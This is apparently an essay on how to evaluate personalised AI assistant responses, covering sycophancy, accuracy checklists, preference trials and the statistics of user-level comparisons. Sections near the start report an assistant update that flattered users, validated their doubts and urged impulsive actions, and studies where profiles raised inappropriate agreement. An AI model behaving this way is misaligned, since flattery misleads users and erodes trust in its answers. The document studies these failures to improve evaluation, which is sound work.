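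Researchers shouldn't simply adjust for all of these traits. A good adapted response should include specific detail that fits the user's situation, so adjusting for that detail would hide a real benefit. Sycophancy, however, may please people without leaving them better off. Reporting how much each trait increased is more useful than combining them all in one adjusted score, because readers can then judge whether people preferred the adapted responses for being helpful or for being agreeable.

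### When users approved of the wrong model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to the use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably added to the problem, because they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

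Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

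A larger trial would probably not have prevented the mistake, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely, and approval was already high. Hiding the models' names or adjusting for length wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because users may have liked the agreeable responses when they read them. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

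The update changed the model for everyone, so it wasn't a test of personalisation. But adapted responses may carry a greater risk of sycophancy, because a profile can reveal which opinions the user wants confirmed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increases it in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, as described earlier, did find more inappropriate agreement when a profile came directly before the question.

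OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. Researchers who compare adapted and generic responses can similarly decide before the trial how much additional sycophancy would be unacceptable. They can then measure sycophancy in both sets of responses and reject an adapted model that exceeds the limit, even if users prefer it.

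## Checking correctness and outcomes apart from preference

People often ask an assistant a question because they don't know the answer, so their preference for an adapted response is a poor test of whether it is correct. Suppose the explanation of lisinopril written for the teenager is gentle and clear but says that the drug lowers potassium. The nurse would notice the error, because lisinopril can raise potassium. The teenager probably wouldn't, and might start taking potassium supplements, which can be dangerous with this drug.

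Users may even favour a wrong response if it agrees with what they already believe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this tendency in three public collections of people's choices between responses, using an automated grader to score how far each response agreed with the user. In one collection, crowdworkers chose the more agreeable response 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 8.6 points on a public voting site and only 1.5 points among annotators from five countries.

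The collections differed more when the user was wrong. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the annotators from five countries leaned slightly against it. So people don't always reward agreement, but researchers can't count on them to penalise it. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, ratings tended to rise with sycophancy.

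### Scoring accuracy and fit separately

Researchers can test accuracy on the same models as in the preference trial, using questions whose answers they already know:

1. Collect the questions. Most should have the same correct answer for everyone, and some should have an answer that depends on a fact about the user.
2. Write a checklist for each question before looking at any profile or response. Each item is something a correct response must say or must not say.
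3. Have the model answer each question without a profile, with a relevant profile and with an irrelevant one.
4. Mark every response against the same checklist, without knowing which condition it came from. Score its fit, meaning how well it suits the user, separately, and report both scores.

A checklist for the lisinopril question might require three facts: the drug blocks an enzyme, blood vessels relax as a result, and swelling of the face or throat is an emergency. It should also fail any response that makes a false claim, such as the one about potassium. The checklist should require only what every reader needs. Items such as "explains what angiotensin II does" and "mentions aldosterone" belong in the score for fit, because the first would mark down the nurse's version for leaving out something she already knows, and the second would mark down the teenager's.

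Some questions have different correct answers for different people. For example, the answer to "Should I start taking lisinopril?" should be no if the user is pregnant. A profile with the relevant facts should make responses to such questions more accurate. If researchers leave these questions out of their test, they can find that adaptation does harm but are very unlikely to find that it helps.

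Irrelevant profiles also need to be chosen carefully. A user's love of jazz is unlikely to affect an answer about potassium, but a history of questions about a diuretic that lowers potassium is a tougher test because the model might wrongly attribute that effect to lisinopril.

### What a combined score hides

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions with known answers. Users prefer the adapted response 60% of the time, but its accuracy is 86%, compared with 90% for the baseline. In this invented example, the results break down as follows:

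| Which response is correct | Questions | Adapted response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 840 | 504 |
| Only the baseline | 60 | 36 |
| Only the adapted response | 20 | 12 |
| Neither | 80 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 |

The adapted response wins 60% of comparisons in every row, so users evidently don't notice the errors. In 44 cases they choose a wrong response over a correct one, and 36 of those wrong responses are adapted. The win rate would have been the same if adaptation had left accuracy unchanged.

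Averaging the win rate and the accuracy gives the adapted response (60 + 86) / 2 = 73 and the baseline (40 + 90) / 2 = 65. The adapted response appears clearly better, although its error rate is 14% rather than 10%, which is 40% more errors. Changing the weights reverses the ranking only if accuracy gets more than five-sixths of the weight, because the adapted response leads by 20 points on wins and trails by 4 on accuracy.

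A few more mistakes might be acceptable in ideas about dinner if people like the responses better, but they probably aren't in advice about a drug. No single weighting of correctness against preference suits both cases, and separate scores let readers decide for themselves how much each matters. The developer can also use the breakdown to find the 60 responses where adaptation introduced errors and check whether those errors are trivial or dangerous.

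### A shared checklist in practice

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses shared checklists to compare responses written with and without a persona. The model was given the persona, for example by being asked to answer as a cardiologist, so the results don't show what happens when a model adapts to a user's profile. But the same design would work well for profiles.

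Ji and colleagues started with real conversations in which a user had given the model a role and then a task. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except that only one included the role, and continued each conversation for three to five turns with a simulated user. A language model wrote a checklist from the version without the role, and a judge marked the responses to both versions against each item. The researchers also added instructions that ordinary software can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a particular phrase. They used separate checklists to score how well responses fitted the role, and only for the version that included it.

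Having a persona raised the score for expert depth in seven of the eight models, by 8 to 20 points in six of them. It also lowered the share of responses that followed the checkable instructions by 17 to 30 points in every model. A reader who wanted expertise might well prefer these responses without checking whether they followed the instructions, but someone who needs output in an exact format would find them unusable.

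Ji and colleagues adjusted for length to check whether longer responses could explain the results. The gain in depth and the loss in instruction-following both remained. In most models, responses with a persona also contained slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics without a source, but this difference was no longer clear after the adjustment. The extra details could still harm users, because they read every unsupported claim in a longer response.

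Three people marked 100 of the pairs by hand and agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with one another. The judge was less reliable at assessing technical correctness. When Ji and colleagues tried judges from other model families, the effect of the persona on correctness changed direction. A checklist for factual accuracy therefore needs answers that someone has already verified, because a judge relying on its own knowledge may make the same mistakes as the model it is marking.

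### Profiles that should make no difference

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* applies this kind of test to questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. The researchers reworded questions from standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge to sound like something a user might type. The largest drop in accuracy from adding a profile was 4.3%. The accuracy table covers only Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

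The rest of the study covers 13 models and reports much larger effects, including an average deterioration of 45.9% in "irrelevant personalization". This figure is based on a judge's scores for how far responses brought in personal details that the question didn't call for, not on accuracy. A model without a profile has no such details to bring in, so the baseline scored close to 100% almost automatically.

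More worryingly, personalised responses can leave out useful options. The researchers collected the options that models suggested for 100 requests for advice, and identified which would be useful to each of 50 personas. Without the persona's profile, GPT-5.4's responses included 87.4% of the useful options; with it, they included 34.2%. A shorter list can be easier to use, so some of this narrowing may be good adaptation. But users can't object to losing a good option they never saw, so a preference trial is likely to miss this loss too.

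The researchers also asked models to consider, before answering, whether the profile was necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6% to 91.0%, but the share of useful options it included rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. Removing visible references to the user can make a response look neutral without restoring the useful options that the profile led the model to omit.

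Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, examine whether an assistant should use a preference at all. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. Their benchmark, RPEval, has 953 test cases, each pairing a request with a stored preference. In each case, the correct decision is to ignore the preference, offer suggestions based on it alongside general ones, or let it determine the whole response.

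When a preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time. Four models did so only 6% to 38% of the time, even though they were prompted to judge whether the preference applied. GPT-4.1 was right in 28% of these cases, compared with 96% of cases where the preference should have determined the response. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 6% or less for the models.

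The models tested in RPEval are now old, and the newest, GPT-5, ignored irrelevant preferences only 12% of the time. The benchmark also doesn't measure factual accuracy. For example, a suggestion to play fast music at bedtime is bad but not false, so researchers should report both accuracy and needless use of a profile.

### When a history resembles the question

*When Personalization Misleads* is closer to the diuretic example. The researchers built a benchmark from the conversation histories of 500 users, pairing each history with one question it could answer and one factual question it could not. They looked for factual questions on topics close to the user's past conversations, to make the model more likely to rely on the wrong information. They scored the two kinds of question separately.

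Three small open models answered the factual questions with relevant parts of the user's history in their prompts, and their accuracy was 9%, 30% and 40%. The researchers then removed the history's influence from the models' internal calculations whenever it seemed likely to distort the answer. Factual accuracy rose to about 81% for all three models.

The correction made the models worse at questions that needed the user's history. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on these questions fell from 35.6% to 25.6%, while factual accuracy rose from 8.8% to 80.8%. The overall score, which is the average of the two, rose from 22.2% to 53.2%. Someone who saw only that average would see a large improvement and miss that the model had become worse at using the user's history.

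These results show how badly a chat history can interfere, but they give little evidence of how often it does. The researchers deliberately chose confusing factual questions, and the prompts told the models to answer from the relevant chat history, which couldn't supply the facts. A prompt that allowed the model to ignore the history would have been a fairer test of an ordinary assistant.

The same work includes a learning experiment in which small language models played pupils and questioned a larger model, the teacher, until they thought they understood the answer. Pupils with a personalised teacher answered 10.5% less accurately on average than those with a standard teacher. But the standard teacher was told to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher was told to answer concisely from the chat history. The standard teacher's pupils may have done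 better because they got fuller explanations. Giving both teachers the same instructions would have removed this problem, though real pupils might still learn differently from simulated ones.

Like profiles, style instructions may cause such errors, since those that Spohn and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on knowledge tests. An accuracy test should therefore use the complete system that users will receive, including any instructions about tone.

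### Evidence of little harm, or of a benefit

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* reports no systematic rise in agreement with factual mistakes with personalisation. The researchers gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy. In the main conditions, the user claimed to believe strongly in one of the wrong answers, and the researchers compared responses with and without a randomly chosen persona before the question.

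The user's mistaken belief accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Without a persona, it lowered accuracy by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. With a persona, the losses were 15 and 16 points. Most models were not significantly more likely to choose the user's wrong answer when they had the persona, and in law Mistral Small chose it less often with the persona (57.2%) than without (67.8%). With about 500 questions in each subject, the comparison for any one model could easily miss a difference of 5 points, but the small change in the averages suggests that personas had little effect overall.

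This is good evidence that a random persona doesn't make models much more likely to give wrong factual answers under pressure. It doesn't show whether a profile can lower accuracy by itself, because the experiment never tested a persona without a mistaken belief. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment couldn't detect misleading explanations or missing warnings.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a rise of 7 points in inappropriate agreement, but their messages were written to draw agreement from a particular persona. The rise came when the model had that persona's profile, and somebody else's profile made little difference. The random personas in the law and philosophy test had no connection to the questions, so we might expect a small effect there, and the two results need not conflict. The effect of a matched profile also varied widely between models, from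 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

The effect of personalisation also depends on the setting. In the experiments with nine models, an automated judge compared personalised and generic responses. For requests for advice, it rated the personalised response as more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of pairs, so adaptation usually made the models more willing to question that view. In debates, it rated the personalised response as more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. Developers who test only advice requests could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who test only debates.

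Adaptation is most likely to improve accuracy when the correct answer depends on the user. For instance, which course a student should take next depends on which ones they have passed. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Movidi and Russell (2025) compared ten versions of a university advising assistant, some of which could use a student's academic record. They report that personalisation improved reasoning, which they measured by combining scores for correctness, relevance and support from the university's documents.

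The evidence for that improvement is weak because the test used only 12 questions, simulated students and an old model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Movidi and Russell also chose questions that favoured standard wording, and a student's record should help more with other kinds of question. In their statistical model, the coefficients for personalisation alone are negative (−0.069 when it affects the search for documents and −0.106 when it is in the prompt), while some of those for personalisation combined with other features are positive (0.041 and 0.044). The meaning of these signs depends on how the analysis codes each feature, so the table doesn't establish that a student's record improved reasoning by itself.

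Movidi and Russell compared each response with one standard answer, and personalised responses scored slightly lower on one measure of similarity in meaning (0.841 compared with 0.848), though higher on another. They argue that personalised responses scored lower because they correctly departed from a generic answer. This is plausible, since a response that lists a student's remaining courses will differ from one that quotes the general rule. But a response that lists the wrong courses will differ from it too. This is a common problem with answer keys, and researchers need to check the list against the student's record to tell the two apart.

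### What people understand afterwards

A response can be accurate and still leave the reader confused. After the teenager has read about lisinopril, researchers could ask them what to do if their face starts to swell. The answer would show whether the teenager understood the explanation, regardless of whether they liked it. For other requests, researchers could check whether the code runs or whether the student enrols on the right course.

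*ReLay* (2026) compares fixed plain-language health summaries written by experts with interactive summaries that a language model adapted to the reader's questions. On average, the 50 participants understood more with the interactive summaries and rated them more highly. Among individual participants, however, ratings and understanding were essentially unrelated, with correlations no stronger than 0.08 in either direction, so we can't infer from the averages that ratings are a reasonable guide to understanding.

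With a sample of 50, a measured correlation of 0.08 would have a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.35, so a modest relationship can't be ruled out. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer how much a person understood from their rating. Besides being personalised, the interactive summaries also differed in who wrote them and in whether readers could ask questions. A wrong-user control would help show how much matching the summary to the reader mattered.

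*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) includes a control of this kind. The researchers changed the order of information in explanations of recommendations, then tested how well participants understood them. Participants answered 86.5% of 244 questions correctly when the order came from their own past behaviour, and 66.0% when it came from another user's. The matching gain, as defined earlier, was 20.5 percentage points on an objective measure.

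Two other ways of ordering the information produced scores of 63.9% and 73.0%. Another user's order did no worse than the first, so the gain from matching the order to the reader probably isn't just due to another user's order being unusually confusing. This is much stronger evidence that adaptation helped the particular reader than a higher rating would be. However, it applies only to understanding the explanation, and people can understand a recommendation that is wrong for them.

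High ratings from automated judges don't guarantee learning either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations meant to teach people a strategy. The explanations were not personalised, but the result bears on any trial that relies on ratings. Language model judges gave higher ratings to explanations generated by language models, yet people who read them did no better than people who worked out the strategy themselves. Short explanations by experts did help learners who had started with higher scores. These results come from exploratory subgroup comparisons. A possible reason for the mismatch is that the generated explanations were longer and better structured, and the judges' criteria didn't penalise the extra complexity.

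Testing people immediately after they read something can miss problems that appear later. A gentle explanation might help the teenager remember the warning signs next month, or it might make the signs sound unimportant. Researchers could repeat the questions after a few weeks and include some that require participants to apply the information to a new situation. They should ask everyone the same questions, because an easier test for the adapted group would make its explanations seem better than they were.

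Some outcomes, such as the shifts in opinion that Hackenburg and Margetts measured, are hard to call benefits, because a message can shift someone's opinion by making them more confident in a false belief. If an assistant adapts its explanation of a vaccine to a worried parent, researchers should check whether the parent's beliefs about the risks and benefits become more accurate, as well as whether they change.

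## Sizing, analysing and reporting the comparison

Suppose 50 users each compare an adapted response with the baseline on each of 20 questions, and the adapted response wins 56% of the 1,000 comparisons. If the judgements were independent, the standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about 53% to 59%, so the adapted response would have a small but clear lead.

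Judgements from the same person are rarely independent, though. A nurse who dislikes a reassuring opening in the explanation of lisinopril will probably dislike it in the next explanation too, so her second verdict adds less information than a verdict from somebody new. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts from the same user, and m the number of verdicts each user gives. The variance of the win rate is then larger than it would be for independent judgements by a factor known as the design effect:

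1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.85, to about 3.1 points, and the interval widens to about 50–62%, so the adapted responses may have no lead.

Spreading the same 1,000 judgements over more people gives a more precise result:

| Users | Questions each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent judgements | 95% interval |
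|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 15.85 | 63 | 44–68% |
| 50 | 20 | 3.85 | 260 | 50–62% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 | 625 | 52–60% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 53–59% |

Asking the 50 users more questions would help very little. Their judgements could never provide more information than 50/0.15, or about 333, independent ones, and the interval would still be about 51% to 61%. Researchers should therefore report the number of users alongside the number of judgements, because the number of users limits how precise the estimate can be.

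Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when their questions come in groups. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this grouping in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same calculation works for users and needs no assumed value of ρ. The analyst scores each verdict 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, subtracts the overall win rate, and adds up the results for each user. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared user totals, divided by the number of judgements.

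### How many users to recruit

Researchers need a value for ρ before a trial and can estimate it from a pilot, but it has to be the right correlation. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the correlation between responses from the same participant was 0.23 for ratings and 0.62 for price offers. Those figures mostly reflect how generous each participant was to every model. When one person rates both responses, that generosity cancels out of the difference, so a high correlation of this kind makes the comparison more precise.

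The design effect depends instead on how much users differ in their preference for the adapted response over the baseline. If the overall win rate is 56% and ρ is 0.15, individual users' long-run win rates have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. Some users would prefer the adapted response three times out of four, and others would usually prefer the baseline.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 56% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 545 independent judgements. If ρ, the correlation between judgements from the same user, is 0.15, they could recruit 545 users for one question each, 175 for five, or 105 for twenty. Five questions each may be a sensible compromise where recruiting people costs more than keeping them for a few extra minutes.

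Detecting a win rate of 53% would take four times as many users as detecting one of 56%, because halving the lead over 50% quadruples the required sample. A wrong-user control is used to measure the gain from matching the profile to the user, which is often smaller than the total gain over the baseline. A trial large enough for the baseline comparison may therefore be far too small to show that the right profile mattered.

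### Allowing for users and questions together

If every user judges the same 20 questions, judgements of the same question are also related. Adaptation might help a lot with the lisinopril question and not at all with one about tax. *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second, because the second also has to account for the choice of questions.

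A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of grouping. For ratings, let D(u, q) be user u's rating of the adapted response to question q minus their rating of the baseline. Then

D(u, q) = μ + b(u) + c(q) + e(u, q)

Here μ is the average gain, b(u) is how far user u's gain differs from it, c(q) is the same for question q, and e(u, q) is whatever remains. The software estimates how much b and c vary and widens the interval for μ accordingly. For wins and losses, the corresponding model is

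probability that the adapted response wins = σ(a + b(u) + c(q))

In this version σ(a) is the win rate for a typical user on a typical question, which is a little further from 50% than the average win rate. If a is 0.4 and only users vary, with a standard deviation of 1, the typical user's win rate is about 60% but the average is about 58.5%. Reports should state which rate they give.

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) gives a worked example from diabetes counselling. Its main model includes an effect for each rater and each patient case, and a second version adds word count to check whether longer answers got higher ratings.

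An interval can be too narrow if the analysis leaves out an effect that matters to the comparison. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that an effect for each group of questions does little for a comparison between models, because it shifts all their scores together. An effect for how generously each user rates overall has the same limitation. Kirk and colleagues' statistical model of ratings includes this generosity effect but assumes that every participant gains equally from individual training.

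That assumption hardly matters for the individually trained model's 5.8-point lead over the off-the-shelf one. It could matter for the 1.5-point lead (standard error 0.68) over the pooled model. If participants' true preferences between those two models varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would rise to about 0.78 and the p-value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.06.

More realistic statistical models usually require more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that p-values rise when the analysis accounts for how the same raters behave across items. The best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

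Resampling by user is a simpler alternative:

1. From the 50 users, draw 50 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the judgements of each user drawn, and calculate the win rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual judgements instead of users would again treat each person's judgements as independent. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where people vote between models, acknowledges that its resampling of single votes can't account for people who voted repeatedly. If users share a set of questions, researchers should resample the questions as well.

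Resampling works poorly when there are few units to draw from. Romanova and colleagues resampled both training runs and users, but three runs allow only ten different combinations, so they gave two intervals for their strictest control. A trial with 20 or 30 users has a milder form of the same problem.

### Which average to report

An average win rate depends on how much weight each user gets. Suppose 10 heavy users judge 60 questions each and prefer the adapted response 65% of the time, while 40 occasional users judge 10 questions each and prefer it 45% of the time. Adapted responses win 57% of all judgements, but the average across users is 49%. The 57% figure estimates how many responses would improve, provided that people ask questions in the same proportions after launch. The 49% figure shows whether the average user would benefit.

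The user groups in UXBench Pro are a real example. Hong and colleagues defined them by how often users reacted to responses and how positively. Silent users reacted to fewer than 1% of their prompts. Critical users gave mostly negative reactions, lenient users gave mostly positive ones, and expressive users gave at least five with a mixture of both. Everyone else went into the light group. The trained judge's verdicts differed widely between the groups:

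| Users | Share of comparisons won by the adapted response |
|---|---|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light | 38.1% |
| All cases together | 45.2% |
| Each group weighted equally | 49.9% |

Silent and light users make up 65.6% of the total, so they pull the pooled figure down. Equal weighting removes the apparent harm, giving a published figure of 49.9%, which is indistinguishable from 50% (p = 0.89). The five rates in the table average 49.1%, so the published figure probably comes from a slightly different calculation.

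The pooled figure describes this collection of cases. The equally weighted figure describes the average group, which helps check that a large group's result doesn't hide a small group's, but no real population has users in those proportions. Neither figure estimates the effect on everyone who uses the assistant. Hong and colleagues started from sessions with negative feedback, limited the number of cases from common tasks, and made sure that lenient and expressive users each supplied at least 10%. To predict the effect of a launch, a developer should weight each group's result by its share of actual users.

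The result for expressive users also needs an interval, which Hong and colleagues don't give. If that group had 100 independent cases, the interval would be about 53% to 72%. The lead would probably remain, but its size would be very uncertain.

The adapted response's win rate varied more across user groups than across subjects. It ranged from 37.8% for law to 50.9% for current affairs across 16 subject areas, a spread of 13 percentage points, compared with 25 across the five user groups. The win rate was 50.2% at the start of a conversation and 41.2% when there was earlier dialogue to draw on.

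The pooled figure also combines seven assistants. GPT-5.5 did better with the profile in all five groups, from 57.1% among light users to 72.0% among critical users, while every other assistant did worse with it in at least three groups. GPT-5.5 was also the only assistant that didn't systematically shorten its responses when given a profile. Some of the losses may therefore come from how most of these assistants adapted, so the pooled figure doesn't show that personalisation fails for silent users in general.

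### Winning more often without doing more good

A win rate can also hide the size of people's gains and losses. Suppose the adapted response is worth 2 points more than the baseline to 70% of users and 6 points less to the other 30%. If everyone chooses the response that is worth more to them, the adapted response wins 70% of comparisons, but its average effect is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4 points.

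More users would not solve this, because one comparison per user can fail to identify the option with the highest average value, even with an unlimited number of users. Aiyer and Shao (2026) start from this earlier result in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* Repeated comparisons by the same user help because a user with a strong preference should choose more consistently than one with a weak preference. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only slowly as the difference in average value shrinks. Public voting sites may still have too few repeats, since Chatbot Arena's early data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

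Their proof assumes that a user's repeated judgements of the same pair are independent, but people remember what they chose a minute ago and may repeat it to be consistent. Asking users to rate both responses is more practical. Researchers who collect only choices should report the result as how often users prefer adaptation, not as the average benefit.

### How different are individual users?

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue that overall rankings of models are a poor guide for most individuals. They ranked up to 20 models separately for each of the 115 users in a Chatbot Arena dataset who had cast at least 25 votes. They then measured how closely each user's ranking agreed with the overall one, using a rank correlation on the same scale as Kendall's tau.

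They turned votes into rankings in two ways. Elo starts every model with the same rating and, after each vote, slightly adjusts the ratings of the two models compared. Bradley–Terry finds the model strengths that best explain all the votes together. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo (95% interval 0.39 to 0.48) and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry (−0.01 to 0.10). With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1.

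Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences. The votes may be too sparse to show that. These users asked 59 different questions on average, which gives each of 20 models about six appearances per user. Suppose that everyone had identical preferences and that the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 12 points. Luck alone would give a win rate based on six votes an error of about 20 points. The correlation between one user's results and the true ones would then be about

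12 / √(12² + 20²) ≈ 0.51

This is a rough calculation, but it shows that a correlation not far from the Elo result could arise without any differences in taste. The Bradley–Terry result is lower than this predicts. But Bradley–Terry can give extreme strengths to models with very few votes, and the same votes produced a clear positive correlation when scored with Elo. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley–Terry may be more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may just be more sensitive to noise.

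They tested whether the average correlation differed from zero. To tell whether tastes differ, they would need to compare that average with the correlation expected if all users shared the same preferences and had equally few votes. They could also split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the overall ranking does.

They also found that the topics and style of a user's questions helped to predict that user's model ratings. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average for everyone. That would be better evidence of real differences, but the test had only 18 users, and the researchers chose the prediction models that performed best on those same users.

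### When chance looks like a difference between users

Suppose that each of the 50 users in the opening example has a true 56% chance of preferring the adapted response on any question. With 20 questions each, the observed win rates would still have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and about 11 of the 50 users would choose the baseline more often than not. A researcher could easily describe these 11 as "users who dislike personalisation" and look for what they have in common.

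Romanova and colleagues tested for this mistake directly. In their news experiment, they calculated how much each user's accuracy fell when another user's history replaced their own. Personalisation seemed to matter a great deal to a small minority. The tenth of users with the largest changes accounted for 51% of the total change. The Gini coefficient was 0.761, on a scale where 0 means every user's change is the same size and values near 1 mean a few users account for nearly all of the change.

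But each user had only about five test articles, so a single article could change that user's accuracy by 20 points. To see what chance would produce, the researchers pooled the results for all articles and reassigned them to users at random, keeping the number per user the same. This preserved the average effect but removed any real differences between users. The Gini coefficient was then 0.758, almost the same as before. When they also removed the average effect, by randomly swapping the labels "own history" and "other history" for each article, it was 0.791, so the apparent concentration was no more than chance would produce.

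The standard deviation of users' effects, a different measure, was 32.3 points, compared with 29.4 after the random dealing, which leaves some room for real differences between users. Subtracting the variances suggests that these real differences have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The observed standard deviation was higher than the chance figure in all six training runs, across two model sizes, but only three of the six gaps were significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. Users may well differ, but five articles per user are too few to identify who benefits.

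The same check works for preferences. Researchers can randomly shuffle all the wins and losses among users, keeping each user's number of judgements the same, and compare the resulting spread of win rates with the observed spread. If users judged different questions, it is better to shuffle results only among similar questions, since differences in question difficulty could otherwise look like differences between users.

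Asking many users a few questions each gives the best estimate of the average, but a decision about one person's settings needs many judgements from that person. With ρ at 0.15 and an overall win rate of 56%, a user who prefers the adapted response in 4 out of 5 trials has an estimated long-run win rate of about 67%, because some of that 80% is probably luck. If the user prefers it in 16 out of 20, the estimate rises to about 75%.

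To find out whether personalisation helps some groups of users more than others, researchers should test the difference in its effect between the groups. A significant result for beginners and a non-significant one for experts doesn't show that the effects differ, since the expert group may be smaller. Researchers should also choose the groups in advance, because testing five groups separately at the 5% level gives about a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result even when there are no real effects.

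### What a report should state

The table shows what readers need, with entries from an invented trial. The intervals use a design effect of 1.6.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Adapted responses are better than the present response, and better than responses adapted to a similar user |
| Baseline | The same model with the same instructions and an empty profile |
| Controls | A response written with the profile of somebody in the same occupation; users preferred their own in 53% of comparisons (49–57%) |
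| Judge | 200 users, who each judged responses to five of their own questions |
| Ties | Users had to choose, so there were none |
| Order | Random for each pair; the left-hand response won 51% |
| Weighting | Every user counts equally; adapted responses beat the baseline in 56% of comparisons (52–60%) |
| Length | Adapted responses were 40 characters longer on average; the win rate at equal length was 54% (50–58%) |
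| Accuracy | 89% on 1,000 separate questions, compared with 90% for the baseline; a difference of −1 point (−2.6 to +0.6) |
| Groups, chosen in advance | Beginners 62% (57–67%), experts 50% (44–56%); a difference of 12 points (4 to 20) |

These results support the first half of the claim but not the second, because users may have liked a response adapted to a similar person just as much. Beginners gained more than experts, and the trial can't rule out a two- or three-point loss of accuracy. A headline giving only the 56% would have omitted all of this.

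Researchers can also publish each verdict with an anonymous label for the user and the question. Readers could then reweight the verdicts to match a different mix of users, or resample the users to check the intervals.
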